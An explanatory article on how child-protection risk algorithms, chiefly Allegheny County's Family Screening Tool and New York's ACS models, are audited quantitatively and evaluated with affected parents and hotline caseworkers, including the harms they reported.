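# Evaluating public-sector risk algorithms with affected families and caseworkers

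## What is being evaluated, and what does participation add?

Public agencies use statistical models to help decide which families to investigate, who gets housing and whose benefit claims to check. A predictive risk model uses administrative records about a person or family to estimate how likely a recorded outcome is, such as a child's entry into foster care. Child protection agencies in at least 11 US states were using predictive tools by 2021, and agencies in at least 26 had considered them, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation.

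The usual way to evaluate such a model is a quantitative audit, which uses recorded data to check its accuracy, its error rates and the differences between groups. In a participatory evaluation, the people a tool scores, or the workers who use the scores, help judge what counts as harm and whether it occurs. Much research of both kinds concerns one tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, has used it at its child-abuse hotline since August 2016.

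### One report, from the call to the investigation

Suppose a teacher worries about a pupil and phones a hotline. The line may belong to the state or to the county. As *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) sets out the procedure, staff on the state line take down the caller's information and forward it, while a call to the county line goes straight to the county's call screeners. State staff also classify the allegation, and the classification settles whether the AFST matters at all. Abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, falls under Child Protective Services, and state law obliges the county to investigate every such report. Neglect, truancy and parents' drug use fall under General Protective Services, where the county may investigate or not. These discretionary reports made up about 82 per cent of the total after the tool arrived,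 by the count in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The software scores both classes, but the score enters the decision only for the discretionary reports, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. (The last two of them helped to build the tool.)

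The screener questions the caller, adds anyone else in the household to the file, and looks each person up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare files with jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and other records. Screeners could search all of this before 2016. But reading the full history of everyone named on a call could take hours, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), and nothing ensured that two screeners gave the same record the same weight. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports more than 80 screening decisions a day. So once the file is complete, the screener runs the AFST and gets a score from 1 to 20 to consider alongside the other information.

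The screener then recommends either screening the report in, which sends it on for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. A supervisor makes the final decision and may disagree with the screener, the score or both. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They reported that a supervisor had to go through an override process to screen out a report with a "mandatory screen-in" score (18 or higher). Despite the label, Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four of these mandatory screen-ins in the tool's early use. Some screeners later described pressure to follow the score, however.

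If the supervisor screens the report in, a different caseworker takes over. This investigator visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has 60 days to finish. Judging from the county's figures, in 2019–21 it opened a case for only about a third of the children it investigated on discretionary reports. An open case can mean monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services, or, often as a last resort, a court order removing the child from home. The investigator, later caseworkers and the family do not see the score, and the Associated Press reported that parents and their lawyers are not allowed to know it.

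### What the score predicts

The AFST estimates the chance of placement (removal from home into foster care) within two years of a report that the county investigates, not the chance of abuse. Placement is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the outcome of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include some of the tool's developers, gave two reasons for choosing it. First, it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, screeners do not decide it, which lowers the risk that workers themselves bring about the outcome the model predicts. The ACLU audit disputes how much protection this gives. The tool influences who gets investigated, and investigations lead to removals, so the tool partly shapes the outcome that developers use to judge it.

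The developers conceded a larger difficulty in their report on the second version, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that true maltreatment rates are very hard and perhaps impossible to establish, and that a model trained on placement may be predicting the agency's response to a family instead of the danger to a child. They therefore checked scores against records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Children on high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later injury visit, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury classed as abusive. As a placebo test, they also checked whether scores were linked to cancer, which a maltreatment score should not track. Across all children, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among non-Black children, though, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, with a wide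 margin of error, compared with 1.60 for abusive injury. These results support the score less firmly than the developers concluded.

Official descriptions sometimes don't distinguish placement from harm. In October 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department had earlier written there that a higher score meant a greater chance of out-of-home placement, which accurately describes how the developers trained the model.

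The developers also had to choose how to turn a probability into a score from 1 to 20. They ranked past records by predicted probability and cut the ranking into twenty equal groups, so a 20 marks the top 5 per cent. The groups cover unequal ranges of probability, so two children who both score 19 may differ more in predicted risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10. The screener also sees a single result for the whole report, taken from the highest-scoring child. The ACLU audit gives the example of three siblings aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The family counts as high risk because of the eldest child's score, even though the allegation concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest.

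Both the model and the rules around it have changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dates Version 1 to August 2016 and Version 2 to December 2018, and by 2023 the ACLU described a Version 3 in use. Version 2 began to take account of the allegation itself and dropped the public-benefit records used in Version 1. In 2018 the developers reported a decision to lower the threshold to 16, but the 2019 documentation puts it at 18 again, in a "high-risk protocol" that covered 24 per cent of all reports.

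According to the latest dated description, from April 2024, that protocol applies to scores of 18 to 20 when at least one child in the household is under 16. The screener sees the label instead of a number, and the software screens the report in unless a supervisor changes the decision. A matching default screens out reports with scores of 1 to 12 when every child is at least seven. In 2019 this low-risk rule required a score below 11 and every child to be at least 12, and it covered only 4 per cent of reports. In October 2026 the county's page still described the AFST as in use but gave no version or threshold, so the last documented threshold, 18, may be out of date.

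### What a quantitative audit computes

Chouldechova and colleagues audited the first version and several candidates to replace it. They had 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each report, but could use only the 46,503 that the county had screened in, because nobody knows what investigating the others would have led to. They trained models on about two-thirds of these and tested them on the remaining 14,417. The new split corrected a mistake in the original evaluation, which had allowed siblings from the same report to appear in both the training and test sets and so made the model look more accurate than it was. They built a copy of the deployed tool under the corrected procedure to represent it in the audit.

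Ranking accuracy concerns order. Take at random one child who later entered foster care and one who did not. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the child who entered care has the higher score:

AUC = P(score of a placed child > score of a child not placed)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The copy reached 0.74 and the best of the newer models reached 0.80. The Version 2 that the county later adopted had an AUC of 0.76, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for all others.

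The AUC needs no threshold, but a hotline does, and every threshold produces errors. The false positive rate is the share of children not placed whom the tool flags anyway:

False positive rate = (flagged and not placed) ÷ (all not placed)

With the cutoff at a score of 16, the copy had a false positive rate of 20 per cent and flagged 54 per cent of the children who entered care. How many children it flags correctly or wrongly depends on how common placement is. In the years before the tool, about 13 per cent of screened-in children entered care within two years. For 1,000 such children, the rates give roughly the following results.

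| | Placed within two years | Not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (16 or higher) | 70 | 174 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 696 | 756 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

About seven in ten flagged children would not have entered care. Those 174 flags were not necessarily mistakes because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a family may warrant an investigation for reasons other than a likely removal. The false positive rate also doesn't measure what the investigation was like for those children and their parents.

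Calibration is the requirement that a score carry the same meaning for every group. For each score *s* and group *g*:

P(placed | score = *s*, group = *g*) = P(placed | score = *s*)

The copy failed this test at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, half of the Black children and 30 per cent of the White children entered care. Taken at face value, this result means the model overestimated risk for White children relative to Black children. But the same gap would appear if courts and caseworkers removed Black children more readily in similar circumstances, and placement records alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

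A disparity is simply the difference between two groups' rates of a decision:

Disparity = rate for group A − rate for group B

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, before the county used the tool, it was 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points once the tool was in use. Among pre-tool reports with the same underlying risk score, the gap was 6 points. Whether the 11-point or the 6-point gap better measures unfair treatment depends on how far the score can be trusted, which an evaluation should help establish.

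These measures also conflict. When placement is more common in one group than another, a calibrated model will generally have unequal error rates, so someone has to choose which imbalance to accept. Chouldechova and colleagues treat that choice as outside the scope of their paper.

### What participation adds

The same paper describes an "oracle test", which is useful for seeing the limits of an audit. The test is to imagine a tool that predicts perfectly which children will enter foster care, with an AUC of 1 and no false positives, and to consider which objections to it remain. Chouldechova and colleagues list several. Placement may track maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. A screening decision may properly depend on factors other than the risk of removal. A prediction also comes without an explanation and doesn't show whether any intervention would help.

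Evaluations of a tool's effects depend on the same kind of data. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, whose study the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised, compared about 31,000 children from before the AFST with about 20,000 from after it. They looked at investigations, opened cases, new reports and removals, all of which the county records. These data would not show that a mother had stopped asking for help because of how an investigator treated her, or that a screener had cut a call short because the score seemed to settle the matter. Both would be process harms, meaning harms from the way a tool alters work or treatment, whatever decision results, and someone has to describe them before evaluators can count them.

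Three choices determine what a participatory evaluation can find: who takes part, what they may question, and who decides afterwards.

Parents who have been through an investigation and screeners who run the tool know different things, so studying one group cannot replace studying the other. Kawakami and colleagues worked only with hotline staff. The 2021 study of fairness notions recruited parents and social workers from across the United States, who were not necessarily familiar with any existing tool. "Affected families" here means parents, children and relatives who have been reported to an agency, or whom it investigates or separates, as well as people a tool could score.

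The scope of the questions matters at least as much. Participants may discuss a setting, such as whether the threshold should be 18 or 16. They may discuss the design, such as why jail records count or why one sibling's score stands for the family. Or they may ask whether the county should have a score at all. The developers did not always have technical answers to design questions, even though such questions can look too technical for outsiders. The ACLU audit notes that they called one cut-off for selecting variables "rather arbitrary", and they described the choice of a 20-point scale as "not a principled decision". If a study asks participants only about settings, their silence on whether the tool should exist is not evidence of consent.

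Once people have given their answers, someone has to decide whether to act on them. This is the oldest problem in the field, and the traditions behind participatory evaluation dealt with it in different ways. Scandinavian participatory design began in the 1970s, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could form their own view of the systems their employers were introducing. Those workers could bargain over the result, whereas families in a hotline's records have no union to bargain for them. Participatory action research, which the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda developed in Colombia in the same decade, widened the scope of participation by having the people under study help set the research question, gather the evidence and use it.

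Programme evaluators took up related ideas, and in 1998 J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore distinguished two strands of participatory evaluation. The practical strand involves stakeholders so that managers will make better use of the findings, while the transformative strand aims to shift power towards people who have little of it. Studies of risk tools include both, and readers who confuse them will misjudge what participants could have changed.

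Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, ranks participation by how much power citizens have. Its eight rungs run from manipulation up to citizen control. Arnstein classes the middle rungs, which include informing and consulting people, as tokenism because people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act. Citizens begin to have power at partnership, where they can negotiate.

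On that ladder, the AFST's screeners are at about the level of consultation, and families are lower. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that leadership has driven changes to the protocols, with input from frontline staff. According to the county's 2024 research summary, participants in discussion groups run by Logan Stapleton and colleagues, including parents, wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. But the summary's list of future tasks covers training for screeners, feedback on their overrides, a clearer display of the score and further studies of impact, none of which gives families a part in decisions.

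## How have families been asked about risk tools, and what harms did they report?

Families have no part in deciding how Allegheny County uses its risk score, but researchers have been asking affected families about such tools since 2018. The answers have varied with the question. People given a scenario mostly comment on how the agency treats the family in it, while those who are free to question whether families should be scored at all often reject the idea.

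### A one-in-five chance

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, reported on workshops with 83 people from families involved in the child welfare system, from child welfare agencies, and from organisations that provide services to families. The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to a summary of the same title by Toi Āria, the project's design partner. The research team included two of the AFST's developers. The project's page, *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, describes the aim as finding out whether the community could help write guidelines for using algorithms in a way people would trust. The page is published by CSDA, a research centre at Auckland University of Technology, and the project covered both New Zealand and the United States.

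*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers worked with a child-protection agency that was developing a model and presented workers and community members with scenarios about particular design choices. The organisers did not ask participants whether an agency should have a model.

*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports reactions to a scenario in which an agency might offer help to a young mother. Participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. But they heard a threat when the offer came with the statement that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and a bigger threat when the chance was 4 in 5. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical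 tool in this setting.

Participants liked the visits, so they objected to the reason given for them. The most likely explanation is that the agency has power over the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient the odds of a heart attack does not decide whether it happens, but a child-protection agency that quotes the odds of placement can ask a court to order it. A mother could reasonably take the figure as a warning about what will happen if she refuses the visits. This would be a process harm even if the visits helped her, and no less of one if the 1 in 5 figure were accurate.

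Across the workshops, Brown and colleagues found that general distrust of the existing system was a major reason for people's low comfort with algorithmic decisions, though workshops like these can't measure how much of the discomfort came from distrust. They proposed greater transparency and better communication as remedies.

The young-mother scenario suggests that the remedy is harder than it sounds. Chouldechova related the research to a framework from organisational psychology that separates several kinds of perceived fairness. Informational justice concerns whether people get a sufficient explanation of a decision, and interpersonal justice concerns whether the people who make and communicate it treat them with dignity. Telling the mother about the statistical tool gives her more information, but participants objected to the agency doing so. If the agency doesn't tell her, she receives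 a home visit without knowing why it chose her.

Accounts of the workshops also differ somewhat on why participants felt uncomfortable. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), a later study of caseworkers' notes, attributes the discomfort in the same workshops to decisions that centred on families' deficits, which perpetuated bias and fed distrust. An agency can address a lack of explanation by explaining the tool better, but a clear explanation may only confirm families' fears if the problem is that the tool looks for what is wrong with them, in records compiled by an agency they already distrust.

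### Asking whether agencies should have a model at all

Stapleton and colleagues tested that possibility. They worked independently of any agency and asked people, more broadly, whether child protection should use predictive risk models at all. Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers.

Thirty-five people took part in seven Zoom workshops, four to seven at a time. Fourteen were parents with experience of the child-protection system, and twenty worked for a child-protection agency or had trained in child social work. These groups overlapped, partly because the parents' organisation that helped with recruitment also trains parent advocates. Several of the workers had themselves been investigated. The rest included attorneys, psychologists and private service providers, but only one former foster youth and one adoptee. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California,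 and only two had much technical knowledge of the models.

Each session ran in the same order. Participants filled in a short survey and then had a 10-minute briefing, with one diagram of how a model learns from past cases and another of where agencies use it. A 60-minute discussion followed, built around three questions:

1. What would be the goals of an ideal system for protecting children?
2. What are the pros and cons of predictive risk models?
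3. How should workers and interventions look in an ideal system?

Two of the three leave models out on purpose, so that people could raise problems with child protection that software would not fix. Participants typed comments into a shared document, which the facilitators kept from one workshop to the next so that later groups could respond to earlier ones. The last 20 minutes were a design exercise. Everyone wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system and presented two of them. The group then discussed where it agreed and made a joint list, but did not have to reach consensus. Afterwards, participants took almost the same survey again.

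The researchers transcribed 10.5 hours of recordings and used thematic analysis, a standard way of finding patterns in what people say. They labelled passages with more than 1,000 short codes, grouped similar codes and drew themes from the groups. This method is good for showing the range of views and the reasoning behind them, but it is little help in estimating how common each view is among affected families in general. The researchers also did not recruit participants in a way that would have allowed such an estimate.

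In the survey, 19 of the 32 people who answered disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. On another question, 26 participants said they did not trust the child welfare system to make unbiased decisions, and one said they did.

An appendix complicates the first result by reporting that 19 participants moved from "neutral" to disagreement on the question about better outcomes between the first survey and the second. Only 8 people are neutral in the main count, so that count must come from the second survey, and if both figures are right, nobody disagreed at the start. Yet Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workshops did not significantly change people's perspectives, and most participants said much the same of their own views. The appendix may contain an error, or "neutral" in the first survey may have meant "I don't know what these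 tools are", an understandable answer from people who had not yet had the briefing. In either case, it seems safest to read the 19 as what people thought after a short explanation and an hour's discussion with others who knew the system, not as an opinion they brought with them.

### What New York parents knew about the scores

Many families with a risk score have never had even a short briefing on the algorithm behind it. For *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025), Ashleigh Washington interviewed 13 Black parents in New York City and read about 1,300 pages of public records on the models that the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses. Two of the 13 parents knew that the agency had algorithms, and none knew that it used their own information to calculate a risk score.

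New York's models serve a different purpose from Allegheny's. ACS introduced the first in 2017 to assess families in preventive services, which are counselling and other programmes meant to make removal unnecessary. A second, from 2018, identifies the cases with the highest risk of severe harm. The agency built both in-house with academic consultants and trained them on cases from 2009 to 2017. The scores help determine how closely staff monitor a family during an investigation, and whether they class it as high or low risk when it is due to leave preventive services.

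Washington found that the models draw on more than 260 data points about parents and children. At least 70 come from the assessment that caseworkers complete during preventive services, which covers coping, mental health and cognitive ability. At least 21 more record enrolments in therapy-based programmes. A family that accepts help therefore adds to the data behind its next score, though one can't tell from these counts whether a given entry raises or lowers it.

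By the time of a later conference abstract, Washington (2026), in *Calculated Risks*, the two models had become five. One of the newer ones prioritises families for housing, and several parents said that a flag from ACS had moved them up the queue for public housing. For those families the flag brought something they needed, although they had to come under the agency's scrutiny to get it. (The essay gives 36 interviews with 13 parents and the abstract 39 with 12. Each parent gave three interviews, so somebody has probably swapped the totals.)

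Parents' lack of knowledge about the tools limits what they can report. According to Washington, parents described "feeling" the effects of algorithmic judgement through the services they had to attend and how caseworkers treated them. But an order to attend counselling could follow from the score, the caseworker's own opinion, or both, and a parent who cannot see the score cannot tell which. Parents can describe the questions, forms and home visits in detail, but not what would have happened without the model.

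### The harms people described

People in these studies described harms they had already experienced, as well as harms they expected a model to cause, based on their long experience with the agency. It helps to distinguish the two because the papers often mix them.

Surveillance was the most insistent concern. In workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues, parents and workers expected models to encourage agencies to take on more cases, intervene more and keep families in the system for longer. They thought a faster process would be good if it got families out sooner, but bad if the agency used the time saved to investigate more of them. One mother predicted more monitoring in "Black and Brown and poor communities". She had once phoned a domestic violence hotline for help, after which the agency investigated her and removed her child.

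The New York interviews include a similar case. In 2023 a 25-year-old student, whom Washington calls Kassy, walked into a police station with her three-month-old son to report that the child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child-abuse hotline. That night ACS caseworkers knocked at her door and told her to undress the baby so they could inspect him. On a later visit a caseworker read quickly through a form releasing the child's medical information, and Kassy signed it without looking closely because "I just wanted them out of my face and out of my life." The agency did not substantiate the allegation but still referred her to preventive services.

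Either woman's call for help could have led to an investigation of her without a model, and neither account shows that a score made matters worse. The New York case also describes how the agency collects its data. Parents told Washington that they had signed medical releases in an emergency room after a child's fall, or from a hospital bed after giving birth. One said that caseworkers stopped her visits with her children, who were in foster care, after she refused to sign. A signature given under this much pressure is poor evidence that the parent agreed to what followed, and the parent's answers may also be incomplete or wrong. Collecting information this way is therefore a harm to the family in itself and a reason to doubt the score.

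Participants also talked about stigma, especially for families that had used public benefits. A parent in one of the 2022 workshops described being left alone with a child, struggling, and going on welfare: "Basically to survive, I get a stigma." Another said that communities "hide in their struggles" when they could be asking for support. A caseworker said that people who have more contact with public services are the ones others constantly report.

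This complaint became somewhat weaker in Allegheny when the second version of the AFST dropped public-benefit records. The wider worry remains because the county also links behavioural health records, and a parent deciding whether to see a counsellor is unlikely to know which models, or which versions of them, take the visit into account.

Parents and workers also feared that a model would be used against them. The mother who had phoned the domestic violence hotline said that parents already have to fight the agency, and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system." Another parent worried that a high score would embolden caseworkers and police to go after a family like "attack dogs". Workers in the same study feared that if they disagreed with the tool and a child died, the score would be used to blame them. One participant said that "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions",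 and participants suspected that agency leaders would use the software as cover for their own decisions.

It is unclear how parents could challenge a score they never see. If a score makes a caseworker visit more often and nobody mentions it, a parent can hardly dispute it the way she could dispute an allegation the caseworker put to her.

The most fundamental criticism of the models' design is that the records they use may measure the child welfare system rather than the risk to a child. A former foster youth who now runs a private child welfare agency told Stapleton and colleagues that if a family has six open cases, the system has failed to help them six times. "It's measuring the system," she said, adding that it reveals nothing about the people. An attorney in another workshop thought a model might as easily be measuring the extent of racism or surveillance as the risk to a child. Others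 disliked being judged by their neighbours' histories. One mother objected to the reasoning that if six in ten people around her have had a case, she will probably have one too.

The AFST's own developers had conceded part of this criticism. The stronger claim, that the records contain no information about parents, is harder to sustain, because the developers' hospital check, despite its weaknesses, linked higher scores to injuries. The records probably contain some information about parents, but nobody has worked out how much, which makes them an awkward basis for a score that screeners read as information about a family.

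Participants also noticed what the records leave out. A parent advocate doubted that a model would account for what a family was already doing to keep a child safe, and several people wanted tools to identify strengths. The same demand has come up outside American child protection, in New Zealand workshops on automated decisions whose participants included young people with experience of care. Toi Āria's *Our projects* quotes one contribution: "Stop focusing algorithms on what you think is the matter with us."

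### Who saw benefits, and what people wanted in place of the models

Some participants in the 2022 workshops saw possible benefits in models, though others were opposed. One, who licensed services for a human services department, accepted that discrimination in the system needed larger reforms but did not expect them overnight. This participant thought that in the meantime a model with the right data might help with daily decisions and "take some of that subjective bias out of it". Three others, including an agency administrator and a project manager, also expected modest benefits if wider changes came too. One parent thought that models might make decisions fairer if they "understood parents more".

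Distrust of the agency explains much of the opposition to the models, as Brown and colleagues had found, but it can't explain all of it. Two child-protection professionals wanted to abolish the child welfare system and keep the tools, while a parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the models completely.

Many of the proposals would use the data to scrutinize the agency. Participants wanted to use administrative records to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes, services and the people who make reports. Some wanted to learn from families who had successfully fought the agency, or to help parent advocates check the agency's claims about parents. Two people suggested a tool for mandated reporters, the teachers, doctors and others legally required to report suspected abuse. It would advise them when a report was unnecessary and where else a family might get help. This task is similar to the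 AFST's sorting of reports, but the tool would be used before the hotline call, and its stated purpose would be to keep families out of the system.

Participants also suggested changes that didn't require a model, including smaller caseloads, better pay and training, and decisions by teams instead of individuals. They wanted changes to the laws on reporting and on ending parents' rights. Several said that the money should go straight to families. Stapleton and colleagues add that developers in Allegheny County received more than $1 million for their work. If agencies kept their models anyway, participants wanted strict rules against reusing data for new purposes, evaluations before and after launch, and for affected families to share in the decisions.

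Several of the proposals met objections, mostly from other participants.

| Proposal | Objection or complication |
|---|---|
| Use models to offer services, and not to choose whom to investigate | Contact with services can itself lead to a report, and some people would be uncomfortable with any label from a model |
| Leave out zip codes and demographic data | The researchers point to earlier work suggesting that demographic data can help to reduce disparities |
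| Let workers overrule the score | Overruling may bring the worker's own bias back in |
| Use checklists or practice guides instead | Workers can fill them in to get the answer they want; one caseworker admitted overriding a checklist "all the time" |
| Abolish the child welfare system and start again | Several parents who were very critical of it preferred to shrink and reform it |

Stapleton and colleagues go further than many of their participants and argue that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all, because people who know the system believe the models do more harm than good, and because workable alternatives exist that need little or no technology. Supporters of the models reply that the realistic alternative is a checklist or an unaided guess, and that the models beat both. The workshops can't settle this, because a proposal from a 20-minute exercise is not yet evidence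 that it would protect children better. Participants did suggest good alternatives, though, and agencies could try some of them, such as smaller caseloads, and measure the results. The argument that the models do more harm than good has stronger support, because participants were speaking about what the agency had done to them.

The two sets of workshops also led to different advice. Brown and colleagues recommended transparency and better communication, which people in the 2022 workshops hardly asked for. When one administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", many others answered that what matters is who applies the label and what they do next. The difference in scope may explain some of this. A scenario about a young mother only lets people suggest changing what the agency tells her, while an open-ended question also lets them suggest giving her the money. But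 the participants and the state of public debate also differed between 2018 and 2022, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

### Parents who helped to set the questions

Academics wrote the questions and analysed the answers in all of these studies. In other research, done in New York, parents did some or most of that work.

The city's agency, ACS, opened itself to one such study in 2020, the year after its commissioner announced that it would become an antiracist organisation. *Racial Equity Participatory Action Research & System Audit* (wallace, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) is a draft report from December of that year by members of the National Innovation Service, an outside group that began its formal research in September. The report covers all of child protection in the city rather than the risk models in particular, though ACS had been running two of them for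 some time by then.

The team first reviewed the agency's policies and existing data, partly to work out what to ask. Parent advocates then helped shape the first focus-group questions and advised on the direction of the research. The team used what parents and advocates said in those first conversations to develop its questions for frontline staff and agency leaders. This reverses the usual order, in which an agency defines the problem and families comment on it. Managers and union leaders also helped shape the questions for staff. The researchers deliberately recruited Black and Brown parents, advocates and workers, and asked all of them how they would define safety for a family involved with ACS, why racial inequities existed and what might reduce them.

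The question about safety matters for risk models because somebody has to decide what a model should predict. wallace and colleagues found that the way ACS defined safety in practice was in fundamental tension with its aim of becoming antiracist. They report that the agency concentrated on the risk of a critical incident and on shielding its leaders from blame. Their recommendations include reorganising the system around safety as families define it and no longer treating poverty as neglect. A model that predicts placement or repeat maltreatment relies on the agency's definition of safety, and participants in a workshop about thresholds would probably never get the chance to point this out.

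Parents did not control every part of the study. The team first discussed examining preventive services, but moved to investigations after conversations inside ACS. The team also depended on ACS for data, and the figures it received were too aggregated for the planned analysis and lacked the variables needed to examine income and poverty. As a result, the statistical half of the audit was little more than a cursory review. The draft's findings rest mainly on interviews and focus groups.

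Rise, a New York organisation of parents affected by child protection, went further by making parents the researchers. Its participatory action research team is a named author of *An Unavoidable System* (Markman, Linares and colleagues, 2021), which reports on a project Rise carried out with the legal organisation TakeRoot Justice in the winter of 2021. The team held conversations with 48 people affected by ACS and collected 58 anonymous surveys from parents. It documented their experiences of what the report calls the "family policing system" and asked what family and community support they would like instead. The report's wording makes its position clear, and its results are better read as testimony from people who want fundamental change than as a survey of all the parents the agency deals with.

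Eight of the nine people behind a second Rise project, *Someone to Turn To*, were parents with experience of the system. Over eight months they wrote about their lives, read, trained, researched community resources and did interviews, and they produced a plan for networks in which parents support one another. Kassy had accepted the agency's preventive services hoping to meet other new mothers. She told Washington she left because it felt more like being the subject of a "social experiment".

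## How have caseworkers been studied, and what harms did they report?

Hotline staff see risk scores that parents never see, but they know most families only from case files. Researchers have interviewed caseworkers, sat beside them as they worked, transcribed their meetings and spent years inside an agency, and the choice of method has affected what they found.

### Sitting beside the screeners

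In contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people do their real work and asks questions as they go. People who have done a job for years leave out many steps when they describe it from memory, and a researcher who is watching can ask about those steps.

Kawakami and colleagues used the method on two visits to the Allegheny hotline within two weeks. They watched screeners handle reports from the first call to the recommendation and asked them to think aloud, saving questions for when the screener was off the phone. They also watched two supervisors make final decisions. Later they interviewed all nine screeners and four supervisors, for an average of about 47 minutes each. Between visits, the team reviewed its notes and added interview questions about recurring subjects, such as how workers talked to each other about scores.

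In 37.5 hours on site, the researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the score. They also watched supervisors make 14 decisions with it in an hour and a half. The study therefore rests on 21 observed uses of the score and on 13 people's accounts of working with it, in many cases for years. This is enough to show that a practice occurs at the hotline, but not how often.

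Twelve of the 13 workers also discussed possible changes to the tool's design. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports those conversations separately.

### Context missing from the score

Screeners tried to work out why a family's record looked the way it did, rather than just adding up risk factors. In one case the researchers watched, a parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past decade, along with other signs of having "started a new life". The screener decided that the old record was irrelevant. Another screener recalled that staff overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the file wrongly included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Missing context could also make a score too low. Workers screened in one low-scoring report because the caller had described a worrying relative who was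 visiting the child, which the model couldn't take into account.

Several workers described "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. Each call adds to the number of past reports, which raises the score. A screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise the dispute, but has nowhere to enter it. The developers added a field for the type of allegation because workers had asked for it, but it offers only broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". Workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed about the design said the rules also required them to include relatives who had died or who played no part in the child's life. All eight who saw a proposed screen for removing such factors thought it would help.

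Observation shows how screeners reasoned about a family, but it can't show whether their explanations were right. A father who phones the hotline to get back at his ex-wife, for example, may still be telling the truth about her. Staff also get little feedback on the outcomes of their past decisions, so they have few chances to learn which of their explanations were wrong.

### Guessing how the score works

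The county publishes technical documents about the AFST but deliberately gives its own staff little information about the model. The designers and administrators worried that workers who understood it would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

So the workers experimented by betting on what a score would be before running the tool. Some ran it with one family member left out, then again with that person included, and compared the results. These experiments gave them a fairly good sense of the model, with some large gaps. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case and saw the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

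Many workers believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. Additional parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims do raise it, but additional children lower it. One supervisor said public assistance records affected the score, although the county had already stopped using them.

These mistakes matter because workers' trust in a score depends partly on what they think is in it. A supervisor who discounts a high score because the family receives benefits is correcting for something the model no longer does. Secrecy also didn't entirely stop workers from adjusting what they entered to influence the score. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering allegation types if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly.

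### Pressure to agree

Staff who disagreed with high scores knew that their overrides of mandatory screen-ins were being counted. They had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often these overrides happened. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, but workers felt that they had exceeded one in some months.

One worker described a typical case in which the allegation is minor and there is no immediate safety concern, but the family's history produces a high score. The screener asks whether the report really has to go for investigation, and the worker helps them think it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgement.

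Another screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, the same screener saw a high score and switched from screening a report out to screening it in, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory threshold, so no rule required the change. The researchers would have concluded from the interview alone that the tool didn't influence this screener.

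Investigators also exerted pressure. They never see the score, and some complained to a supervisor about cases they had received only because of it. The supervisor found this "tricky" because the decision was hard to explain. While the researchers were present, the same supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid overloading investigators.

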